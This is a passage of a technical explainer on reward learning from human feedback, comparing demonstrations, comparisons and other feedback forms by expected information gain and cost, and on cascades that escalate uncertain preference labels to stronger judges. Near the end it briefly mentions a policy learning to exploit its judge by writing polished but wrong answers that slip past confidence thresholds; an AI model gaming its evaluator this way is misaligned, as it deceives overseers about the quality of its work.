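|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | The chosen behavior |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | The behavior shown |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
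| Emergency stop | Stopping the robot or leaving it alone | Staying in place from then on, or the robot's planned path |
| Reward or punishment | Approving or disapproving | The behavior just seen, or the one the person had expected |
| Instruction, such as "avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person could have given | Any path that fits the instruction |

The model extends to language models. An edit would be a choice among all the edits the user could have made, and a thumbs-down would mean the user had expected something better.

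Because every form gives a probability for each answer, any of them can update the same belief about the reward by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$$

If the answers are independent given the reward, the developer multiplies their probabilities, even when one is a comparison and another is a correction. When people can choose the form of their feedback, their choice also gives information. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who turns a robot off has decided not to correct it.

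The set of options is the weakest part of the model, because the developer knows it for a comparison but has to guess it for a demonstration or an edit. A user who leaves a clumsy paragraph unchanged may like it, or may not have thought of changing it.

### Calculating the expected gain

Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the form of feedback with the largest expected gain:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

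The average is over the rewards the developer considers possible and the answers each would produce. $P(c)$ is the probability of an answer before the developer knows which reward is correct. The gain is large when each possible reward makes one answer very likely and that answer differs from reward to reward. Fisher information measured the value of different pairs within one form of feedback, while this gain can also compare different forms.

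Suppose a user is equally likely to be an expert who wants only the result of a calculation or a beginner who wants to see every step. Each type of user corresponds to one candidate reward, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which reward is correct. The user's reliability is 2.

The developer could ask the user to compare two drafts, one terse and one with more steps. The expert's reward is 1 point higher for the terse draft, and the beginner's is 1 point higher for the other. Either user picks the preferred draft with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88 percent. The answer therefore raises the developer's belief in the user type that prefers the chosen draft from 50 to 88 percent. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, a gain of 0.47 bits.

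Alternatively, the developer could ask the user to write an answer, which might be a bare result, a full explanation or one of 40 compromises between them. The user's ideal answer is one of the two extremes and is worth 3 points. The other extreme is worth 0, and each compromise is worth 1. The user writes one of the extremes 57.8 percent of the time, and it is nearly always the ideal answer, so only 0.025 bits of uncertainty about the reward remain. Otherwise the user writes a compromise, which is equally likely under both rewards and so gives no information about which is correct. The expected gain is $0.578 \times 0.975 \approx 0.56$ bits, so the rule selects a written answer.

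### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight gridworlds, which are simulated maps of 25 by 25 colored cells. A path's reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in the cells it crossed. The algorithm learned the reward from answers to ten questions about four of the maps, and the researchers checked the learned reward on the other four. They repeated this with 50 different true rewards.

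Demonstrations worked best early, when the algorithm had little information about the reward, and comparisons worked best later. Demonstrations alone soon stopped improving the reward estimate much, while comparisons alone took longer but eventually gave a more precise one. Using both led to less lost reward than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions to reach this result than comparisons alone.

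Comparisons were better for the later refinements, even though demonstrations are a richer form of feedback. A person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path, while a person making a comparison chooses between two. This result is evidence against always moving to richer feedback as training continues. Developers of language models already use demonstrations first when they fine-tune on written answers before collecting comparisons.

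But the simulated person answered without error and could always identify the better path, however close the two were. With real judges, later comparisons are often near-ties, so the experiment left out the main reason for moving beyond comparisons. The algorithm also chose the question that would leave the fewest rewards still possible, rather than calculating expected information gain. It judged demonstrations by the average case and comparisons by the worst case. This bias favored demonstrations, so it can't explain why comparisons did better later.

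### Why comparisons can narrow the rewards further

A proof from 2026 helps explain this pattern. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If an error-free answer prefers behavior $a$ to behavior $b$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) \ge 0$$

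where $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ list the features of the two behaviors. Each answer therefore rules out some weights.

For example, suppose response X is accurate and clear, Y is only accurate, and Z is only clear. A demonstration of X shows that it is at least as good as Y and Z, so neither accuracy nor clarity has a negative weight. Repeating the demonstration adds nothing. A comparison between Y and Z also shows whether accuracy or clarity matters more, which rules out half of the remaining weightings.

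Larian and colleagues state that with unlimited error-free feedback in a single environment, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two behaviors, including two poor ones, while demonstrations show only that the best behavior beats the rest. But the set isn't strictly smaller than the one demonstrations leave when the reward has only one feature, because both kinds of feedback can then show only whether that feature's weight is positive or negative.

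The advantage of comparisons over corrections depends on another assumption, that comparisons can use paths with different starting points. A correction compares two paths with the same starting point. In language model training, the starting point is the prompt, and developers usually compare responses to the same prompt. These comparisons cover the same pairs as corrections, so the proof doesn't show an advantage for them. The advantage over demonstrations remains, because judges can still compare two imperfect responses to a prompt.

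With only five questions of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most. A demonstration indicates that one behavior is preferred to many alternatives, while a comparison rules out only the reward weights that disagree with one choice. The advantage of demonstrations matches the order in Jeon and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of question can matter more than the form of feedback. Larian and colleagues used a simulated teacher who knew the true reward to select the most useful maps and questions. The learned rewards then lost little or nothing on new maps with any of the four forms. When questions were selected randomly, emergency stops beat comparisons in one of the two domains, where the robot had to avoid lava. The simulated stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. A developer doesn't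 know the true reward, so they couldn't select questions as well as this teacher.

### How reliability changes the best form

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that the best form of feedback also depends on how reliably people answer. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when reliability was low and less informative when it was high, even if people were equally reliable at both.

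The same thing happens in the example with the expert and the beginner:

| Reliability $\kappa$ | Gain from comparing two drafts | Gain from a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 0.47 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.91 bits |

At a reliability of 0.5, the user writes a compromise 92 percent of the time, which reveals nothing about which reward is correct. A comparison excludes the compromises, so the user has to make a choice that depends on the correct reward. Ghosal and colleagues give the same explanation with a similar artificial example. They also describe an opposite effect when the developer is uncertain about many qualities, because a comparison may test one that this user doesn't care about, while a demonstration can show which ones matter to the user.

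A developer who overestimates reliability will give mistakes too much weight. Suppose a user accidentally chooses a response that scores 2 points lower under the true reward. Under that reward, the choice has a probability of 12 percent if the developer assumes a reliability of 1, but only 0.25 percent if the developer assumes 3, so one mistake can almost rule out the true reward. Underestimating reliability did less harm in the simulations, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

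That advice is less useful for choosing the form of feedback. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations were very unreliable. An algorithm set to the same moderate reliability for both chose worse questions, partly because that setting was too low for comparisons.

The researchers also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating reliability separately for each form of feedback improved learning from demonstrations and helped especially when the algorithm could choose between the two forms. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

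Developers could estimate annotators' reliability in a similar way, by having them apply a known rubric and counting their mistakes. This works best for random errors. Fitting a reliability level improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted, but not from simulated people who were too optimistic. Similarly, a lower reliability level can't fully describe judges who consistently overlook the wrong notice period in a contract.

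### Information per unit of effort

A more informative question may not be worth the time it takes. In the example with a reliability of 2, suppose comparing the drafts takes one minute and writing an answer takes five. The comparison yields 0.47 bits per minute and the written answer 0.11. In five minutes, five independent comparisons of this kind would yield 0.93 bits in total, compared with 0.56 for one written answer.

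Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, choose questions by this rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\text{expected cost of the answer}}$$

Their task was to learn which words have positive or negative associations. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed people recruited online and kept data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. They estimated that picking from a list of $n$ words takes $4.01 + 0.63n$ seconds and ranking the list takes $4.41n - 0.32$ seconds.

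They then simulated the answers from existing word ratings and measured how many questions it took to classify 75 percent of test words correctly. Multiplying this by the time per question gives the total time:

| Question | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
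| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85 percent but the time by only 42 percent. Picking a word was slightly faster overall, although ranking had higher estimated rates for lists of the same length. Bits per second is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly accuracy improves.

Ranking ten words had the highest estimated rate of any question, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by rate cut learning time by more than 57 percent compared with using labels alone. Among questions that asked for one word from a list, a list of three was best. When the researchers assumed different response times, the best question became a choice between two words, so the result depends on the interface as well as the information in the answer.

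These times can't be applied directly to language model responses, which take much longer to read than a single word. With long responses, most of the effort goes into reading, which is why marking passages added so little time in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. The rate rule would therefore often favor asking for more detail about text the person has already read over asking them to rank more responses.

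### The "Adaptive Querying" rule

A developer may also have to consider whether people will answer at all. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Anand and Saisubramanian include this in a rule for teaching robots to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The robot can ask for approval, corrections, a choice between two actions or a demonstration, among other formats. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

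1. It groups similar situations and selects more questions from groups where feedback has contradicted its predictions.
2. It chooses a format and asks for feedback on the selected situations.
3. It trains a model on all the answers so far to predict how severe an action's side effects will be.
4. It updates its score for the format it used.

The robot chooses the format with the highest value of

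$$\frac{p_f}{V_f\,k_f} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the person answers in format $f$, $k_f$ is the cost of an answer in that format, $t$ is the current round, and $n_f$ is the number of answers the robot has received in that format. The second term encourages the robot to try formats it has rarely used, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero in that term.

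Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain, but the printed formula divides by it, so a larger $V_f$ lowers a format's score. Suppose approvals have $p_f = 0.9$, $k_f = 1$ and $V_f = 0.5$, and corrections have $p_f = 0.6$, $k_f = 3$ and $V_f = 0.1$. The first term is 1.8 for approvals and 2.0 for corrections, so corrections score higher if the second terms are equal. If the formula multiplied by $V_f$ instead, the first terms would be 0.45 and 0.02, and approvals would score higher.

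$V_f$ measures how much the collected answers still differ from the model's predictions after training, so it is small when the model has learned to reproduce the answers. Dividing by $V_f$ therefore favors formats that the robot learns from easily, which may be why the printed rule does it. This is a sensible aim, but it differs from choosing the question whose next answer would reduce uncertainty most.

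The researchers tested the rule in four simulated tasks, including navigation, pushing a box and an Atari game. They report that it caused about as much harm from side effects as the alternatives, or less. The alternatives included always using the lowest-cost format, always using the format people were most likely to answer, and Ghosal and colleagues' method. In the navigation task, avoiding harm raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36.1 to 49.2, compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew all the side effects in advance.

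The best order of formats depended on the task. In the box-pushing task, asking for demonstrations before corrections caused less harm on a small budget, while the opposite order was better in the vase task. The robot knew how much of the budget each format would use and how likely people were to answer, and the method assumes that their answers are accurate. With real annotators, the budget used, the response rate and the accuracy would all be less certain.

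Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also found that the best form varied between tasks. They compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. With error-free feedback, the best results generally came from descriptions, which gave a score to a whole group of similar situations, and from comparisons between such groups, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

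A description in this study resembles a rubric criterion because it applies to many cases at once. But the simulation calculated each score by averaging the true rewards in the group, which a person could not do reliably. Metz and colleagues also used similar numbers of answers for each form of feedback, although a person might need much longer to describe a group of situations than to compare two.

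### Applying the rule to language models

All this evidence comes from simulated robots, games, and the classification of words and images, and none of the experiments trained a language model. Only two of the studies involved people. Seven people gave feedback in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured people's response times. The evidence supports comparing forms of feedback by what their answers would reveal, but it can't show which form is best for a particular language model.

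To apply the rule, a developer would need a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate functions with four weights each, while a neural reward model can have billions of parameters. The developer could train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, although the models may all make the same mistake. It may be easier to consider only a few trade-offs, such as accuracy against clarity, as MPG-DPO does when it chooses pairs.

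The developer would also need the probability of each answer under each reward. These probabilities are simple to calculate for a comparison but very hard for a critique, because a person could write almost anything. Sorting critiques into a short list of complaints would make the calculation possible but lose detail, such as the correct notice period. The developer would need to estimate reliability and time separately for each form of feedback, and probably for each kind of task, since someone who can compare two legal answers may be unable to correct either. The developer could also include a more capable judge as another option, with its own reliability and cost, though a confidence threshold is a simpler way to decide when to change judges.

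Expected information gain can also favor questions that don't matter. Half a bit about whether a user likes warmer thank-you notes counts as much as half a bit about whether the user needs a safe painkiller dose, and some information about the reward would not change the policy. The developer could instead estimate how much each answer would improve the policy's responses, but this requires knowing how much each improvement matters.

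A small trial would avoid most of these estimates. The developer could collect comparisons, marked passages and edits for similar prompts, spending an equal number of annotator hours on each, then train a copy of the policy on each set and measure how often each copy still makes the errors that matter. The developer would have to repeat the trial as the policy improves, because the best form of feedback early in training may not be the best later.

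## Deciding when to escalate, and to whom

Calculating the expected information gain of every possible question is impractical for a large language model, so developers need a simpler rule for when to ask for better feedback. They can have a cheap judge label every pair, then send the pairs whose labels look unreliable to a more capable judge. This works only if the rule correctly identifies unreliable labels and the second judge labels those pairs more accurately.

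### Signals that could trigger a switch

Several signals can show that pairwise feedback is failing, but none identifies the cause by itself:

| Signal | What it detects | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| High tie rate | Judges see little difference between responses | Equally good responses from differences that judges miss |
| Verdict changes when the responses swap places | The judge's choice depends on position | A near-tie from a clear difference that the judge can't detect |
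| Annotators disagree | No single label fits everyone | Random error from missed facts, different values or unclear wording |
| High reward-model uncertainty | The prediction is unreliable | A near-tie from a pair unlike the training data, unless the measure separates them |
| Wide margin | Further training on the pair will change little | A correct label from a wrong one that the model has learned |

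A tie rate describes a whole batch, so a developer can use it to decide whether to change the question for the next round, but not to pick out individual pairs. Measuring disagreement requires at least two labels per pair. The other three signals are available for each pair without extra human labels.

An AI judge's confidence, the probability it gives to its own verdict, is another signal, but it can be misleading. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages, and every pair had a clear winner. Swapping the order of the passages changed the models' choice in 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When a model made the same choice in both orders, it was right 85 to 93 percent of the time.

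Confidence hardly differed between right and wrong choices. For one model, it averaged 0.979 on correct choices and 0.963 on wrong ones. In about three quarters of the pairs where swapping the passages changed the choice, confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. For these small models, a changed choice was therefore a much better trigger for escalation than low confidence. But it did not mean the passages were similarly relevant, since the choice also changed in nearly a third of the pairs where one of the best passages was paired with an irrelevant one.

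### Escalating unfamiliar pairs

A stronger judge is more likely to help with an unfamiliar pair than with a near-tie. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a measure of uncertainty that separates the two. Their reward model reads both responses and estimates the reward gap. It also calculates

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

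Here $\phi$ is a vector describing the new pair, $\phi_i$ describes training pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability for that pair. $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are fixed settings, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum has the same form as the Fisher information matrix in D-optimal design, so $u$ is large when the training pairs provide little information about pairs like the new one. A near-tie that resembles many training pairs has a low $u$, so the reward model's prediction is kept.

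The researchers trained this reward model on 6,766 human comparisons and used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the strong judge. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 preference pairs, the reward model alone was right 87.3 percent of the time. Sending the most uncertain 9.2 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2 percent, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 87.5 percent. Sending every pair raised it to 92.3 percent.

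The benefit was smaller for a policy trained with the labels. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and training made a response more likely if its estimated reward was higher than those of the other three. Escalating 9.0 percent of the comparisons produced a win rate of 28.9 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.1 percent without escalation and 27.7 percent with random escalation.

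### What a 10 percent budget buys

If a rule escalates a share $e$ of the pairs, the share of correct labels rises by

$$\text{gain} = e\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the first and second judges on the escalated pairs. In the RewardBench experiment, escalating 9.2 percent of pairs raised accuracy by 1.9 points, so DeepSeek-R1 must have been roughly 20 points more accurate on those pairs. Across all pairs, it was only 5 points more accurate.

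Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and can afford to have people relabel 1,000 of them at a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate for a human preference. The result depends on which pairs the rule selects:

| Pairs sent to people | Assumed advantage over the first judge | Extra correct labels | Cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most unfamiliar 10 percent | 20 points | 200 | $5 |
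| A random 10 percent | 5 points | 50 | $20 |
| Near-ties with a reward gap of 0.1 | 2.5 points | 25 | $40 |

The last row assumes that the first judge picks at random and that a person picks the better response 52.5 percent of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Those labels also matter less, because mistakes on near-ties reduce reward only slightly. A developer should therefore use a small sample to estimate how much the second judge improves the labels, instead of assuming that the most uncertain pairs are the best ones to escalate.

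A fixed threshold won't keep the share of escalated pairs at 10 percent. In the experiments by Xu, Lu and colleagues, the same threshold escalated 42.5 percent of pairs on RewardBench and 9.0 percent during policy training. Escalating the most uncertain tenth of each batch would keep the number of calls steady. The time spent judging could still vary, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 9.2 percent of pairs added 138 seconds to the run, compared with 101 seconds for the same number of random pairs.

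### Sending probable labeling errors to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for pairs that an AI labeler has probably gotten wrong and send those to people. Their method works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The method sorts the pairs by the score of the labeled winner minus that of the labeled loser.
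3. The method finds two bends in the resulting curve. Before the first, called the elbow, the reward model strongly agrees with the labels. After the second, the knee, agreement drops sharply.
4. If the difference at the elbow is 3, for example, the method treats pairs below −3 as almost certainly mislabeled and can reverse their labels automatically. People start labeling from that point.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that lie safely above the knee. The method then sorts the pairs again.

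The researchers ran up to five rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the last reward model to label the rest. People labeled the equivalent of 6 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 7 percent of a dataset of Reddit summaries. On held-out pairs, agreement with human labels rose from 74.7 percent for GPT-4o to 89.6 percent on Anthropic's data, and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent on the Reddit summaries.

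They then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the results with the model from before preference training:

| Source of labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that RLTHF beat full human labeling because it leaves out noisy labels. How the method used the human labels also mattered in one experiment on the Anthropic data. The full method reached 87.7 percent accuracy after five rounds, while a version that neither repeated human labels nor excluded doubtful AI labels reached 75.8 percent, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7 percent).

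The human labels came from the existing datasets and seem to have been unusually easy to predict. A developer whose labelers disagree as often as InstructGPT's did should expect smaller savings.

The selection rule also misses systematic errors. If GPT-4o usually picks the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the resulting errors will sit at the top of the curve, where nobody relabels them. To guard against this, the method has people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1 percent of the data. It may reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a mild bias. At the bottom of the curve, a correct label can look wrong if it reflects an unusual preference, and reversing it automatically would remove that preference from the data.

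### Judge cascades with a limit on errors

A judge cascade accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the pair to a stronger judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this requires the judge's confidence to reflect how likely it is to be right, and that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. The threshold therefore needs checking against human labels.

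*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) estimates a judge model's confidence by showing the model a few of one annotator's choices and asking how that annotator would judge the new pair. It repeats this with examples from other annotators and averages the answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points on one dataset.

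The method then sets a threshold for each judge using about 500 human-labeled pairs. In a small sample, the observed error rate above a threshold can be lower than the true rate. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, for instance, the true error rate could be as high as about 15 percent, at 90 percent confidence. The method therefore uses this upper limit instead of the observed rate, and lowers the threshold only while the limit stays within the developer's target.

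The cascade starts with Mistral-7B and moves to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, when the previous model's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no label. The cascade was tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85 percent agreement with people. With one simulated annotator, it labeled 60.9 percent of the pairs, matched people's choices on 85.2 percent of those, and cost about a third less than using GPT-4 on every pair. GPT-4 alone matched people's choices 77.8 percent of the time, but it labeled every pair. With five simulated annotators, the cascade labeled slightly more pairs (63.2 percent) but cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per pair.

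People also found the unlabeled pairs harder. On average, 81.5 percent of annotators chose the majority answer on them, compared with 90.2 percent on the pairs the cascade labeled. An even stronger judge may not resolve such disagreements, so these pairs are good candidates for a different question.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also limits the error rate, but measures uncertainty by having the judge compare the responses in both orders and averaging the two probabilities that response A is better. If the judge gives A 95 percent when it comes first and 15 percent when it comes second, the average is 55 percent, so the method treats the pair as very uncertain, even though either order alone would have suggested a confident verdict.

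The method then chooses the most permissive threshold for which the human-labeled pairs satisfy

$$\text{wrong verdicts accepted} \;\le\; \alpha \times \text{verdicts accepted} \;-\; 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. With a target of 10 percent and 100 accepted verdicts, at most 9 can be wrong. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on a new pair. The researchers prove that the expected number of wrong verdicts is then at most $\alpha$ times the expected number accepted.

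This is an average over possible sets of human-labeled pairs, so the error rate can exceed the target for a particular set. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter. It holds for at least 90 percent of the sets, and with 100 accepted verdicts and the same target, it would allow only 5 errors.

The table shows SCOPE's results with a target error rate of 10 percent:

| Judge | MT-Bench, share accepted | Chatbot Arena, share accepted | RewardBench, share accepted |
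|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

The average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent in every case. When the judges labeled every Chatbot Arena pair, they were wrong on 20 to 25 percent of them.

A developer may not be able to stay within both an error limit and an escalation limit. On Chatbot Arena, even the best of these judges would have to escalate more than 40 percent of pairs to keep its own error rate at 10 percent. A developer who can escalate only 10 percent has to accept more errors or start with a better judge.

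The guarantees are harder to rely on during policy training. Both assume that the new pairs resemble the human-labeled ones, but the policy's responses change as it learns. Jung and colleagues found that their method still met its targets when the new pairs came from different models, but a policy that learns to exploit its judge could cause a more harmful shift. Developers would need to label a fresh sample and set the threshold again in each round. SCOPE's tests also excluded ties, so they don't show how it handles pairs that people consider equally good.

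### When both judges make the same mistakes

A cascade can beat its stronger judge only if the cheaper one is right on some pairs that the stronger one gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found few such cases. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three inexpensive language models. The judges applied rubric criteria to essays, conversations and other texts in nine test sets with human labels.

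In most of the test sets, Jev was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as a cascade requires. But on the 84 errors where Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the human raters often disagreed about them.

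When the researchers chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, a cascade from Jev to a language model did worse than the best single judge in six of the nine test sets, by up to 7.3 points. Its largest gain was 1.5 points. Still, in seven test sets, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half its cost.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. With a threshold set in advance, the cascade escalated 31 percent of 1,610 preference pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of the cost. On two new sets of difficult questions, where Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to escalate 74 percent of pairs.

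The second judge probably explains part of the difference between the studies. In a wider set of judgments by Li, Miao and colleagues, Jev and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, but GPT-6 was 7 points more accurate where it was lower. Many of their questions also had answers that a reasoning model could check, whereas most of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria required ratings of quality. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried more expensive models from the same companies, but these repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

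The cost saving also depends on which judge the cascade is compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as accurate as GPT-6 on the main preference benchmarks at half the price, so a developer could have saved nearly as much by switching judges instead of building a cascade.

Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was better presented. Among verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5 percent when the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9 percent when the worse answer was more elaborately written. When Jev had to check general responses for false claims without a source, it was right only 53.5 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. A policy that learns to write polished but wrong answers would therefore produce the errors that a confidence threshold is most likely to miss. Developers can look for these errors by having people check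 a small random sample of confident verdicts.

### Changing the question as well as the judge

All these methods change who judges a pair, but the judge still decides which response is better. Changing the judge helps when the first one is weak or unfamiliar with the material. Asking a different question may be more useful when capable judges still disagree, or when they agree but miss a flaw.

Researchers have separately tested parts of a scheme that would move a language model from comparisons to graded preferences, rubrics and critiques as it improves. Critique-GRPO has the policy use critiques to revise its answers when every attempt at a problem fails, CriterAlign splits tied criteria into narrower ones, and the Adaptive Querying rule switches between forms of feedback in simulated tasks. None of these experiments tested the whole scheme on one language model.

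A developer could combine the parts in this order:

1. A cheap judge compares the two responses in both orders.
2. If the verdict changes or the pair is unlike the training data, a stronger judge compares them.
3. If the stronger judge also can't choose reliably, it looks for a specific difference and checks whether that difference matters.
4. If people disagree about the answer, the developer finds out why before collecting more labels.

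A developer could test such a scheme by training three copies of a policy with the same feedback budget. The first would receive only comparisons, the second richer feedback on the pairs the rule selects, and the third the same kinds of richer feedback on random pairs. Richer feedback could improve the policy even if the rule chose pairs no better than chance, so comparing the second and third copies would show whether the rule is useful.
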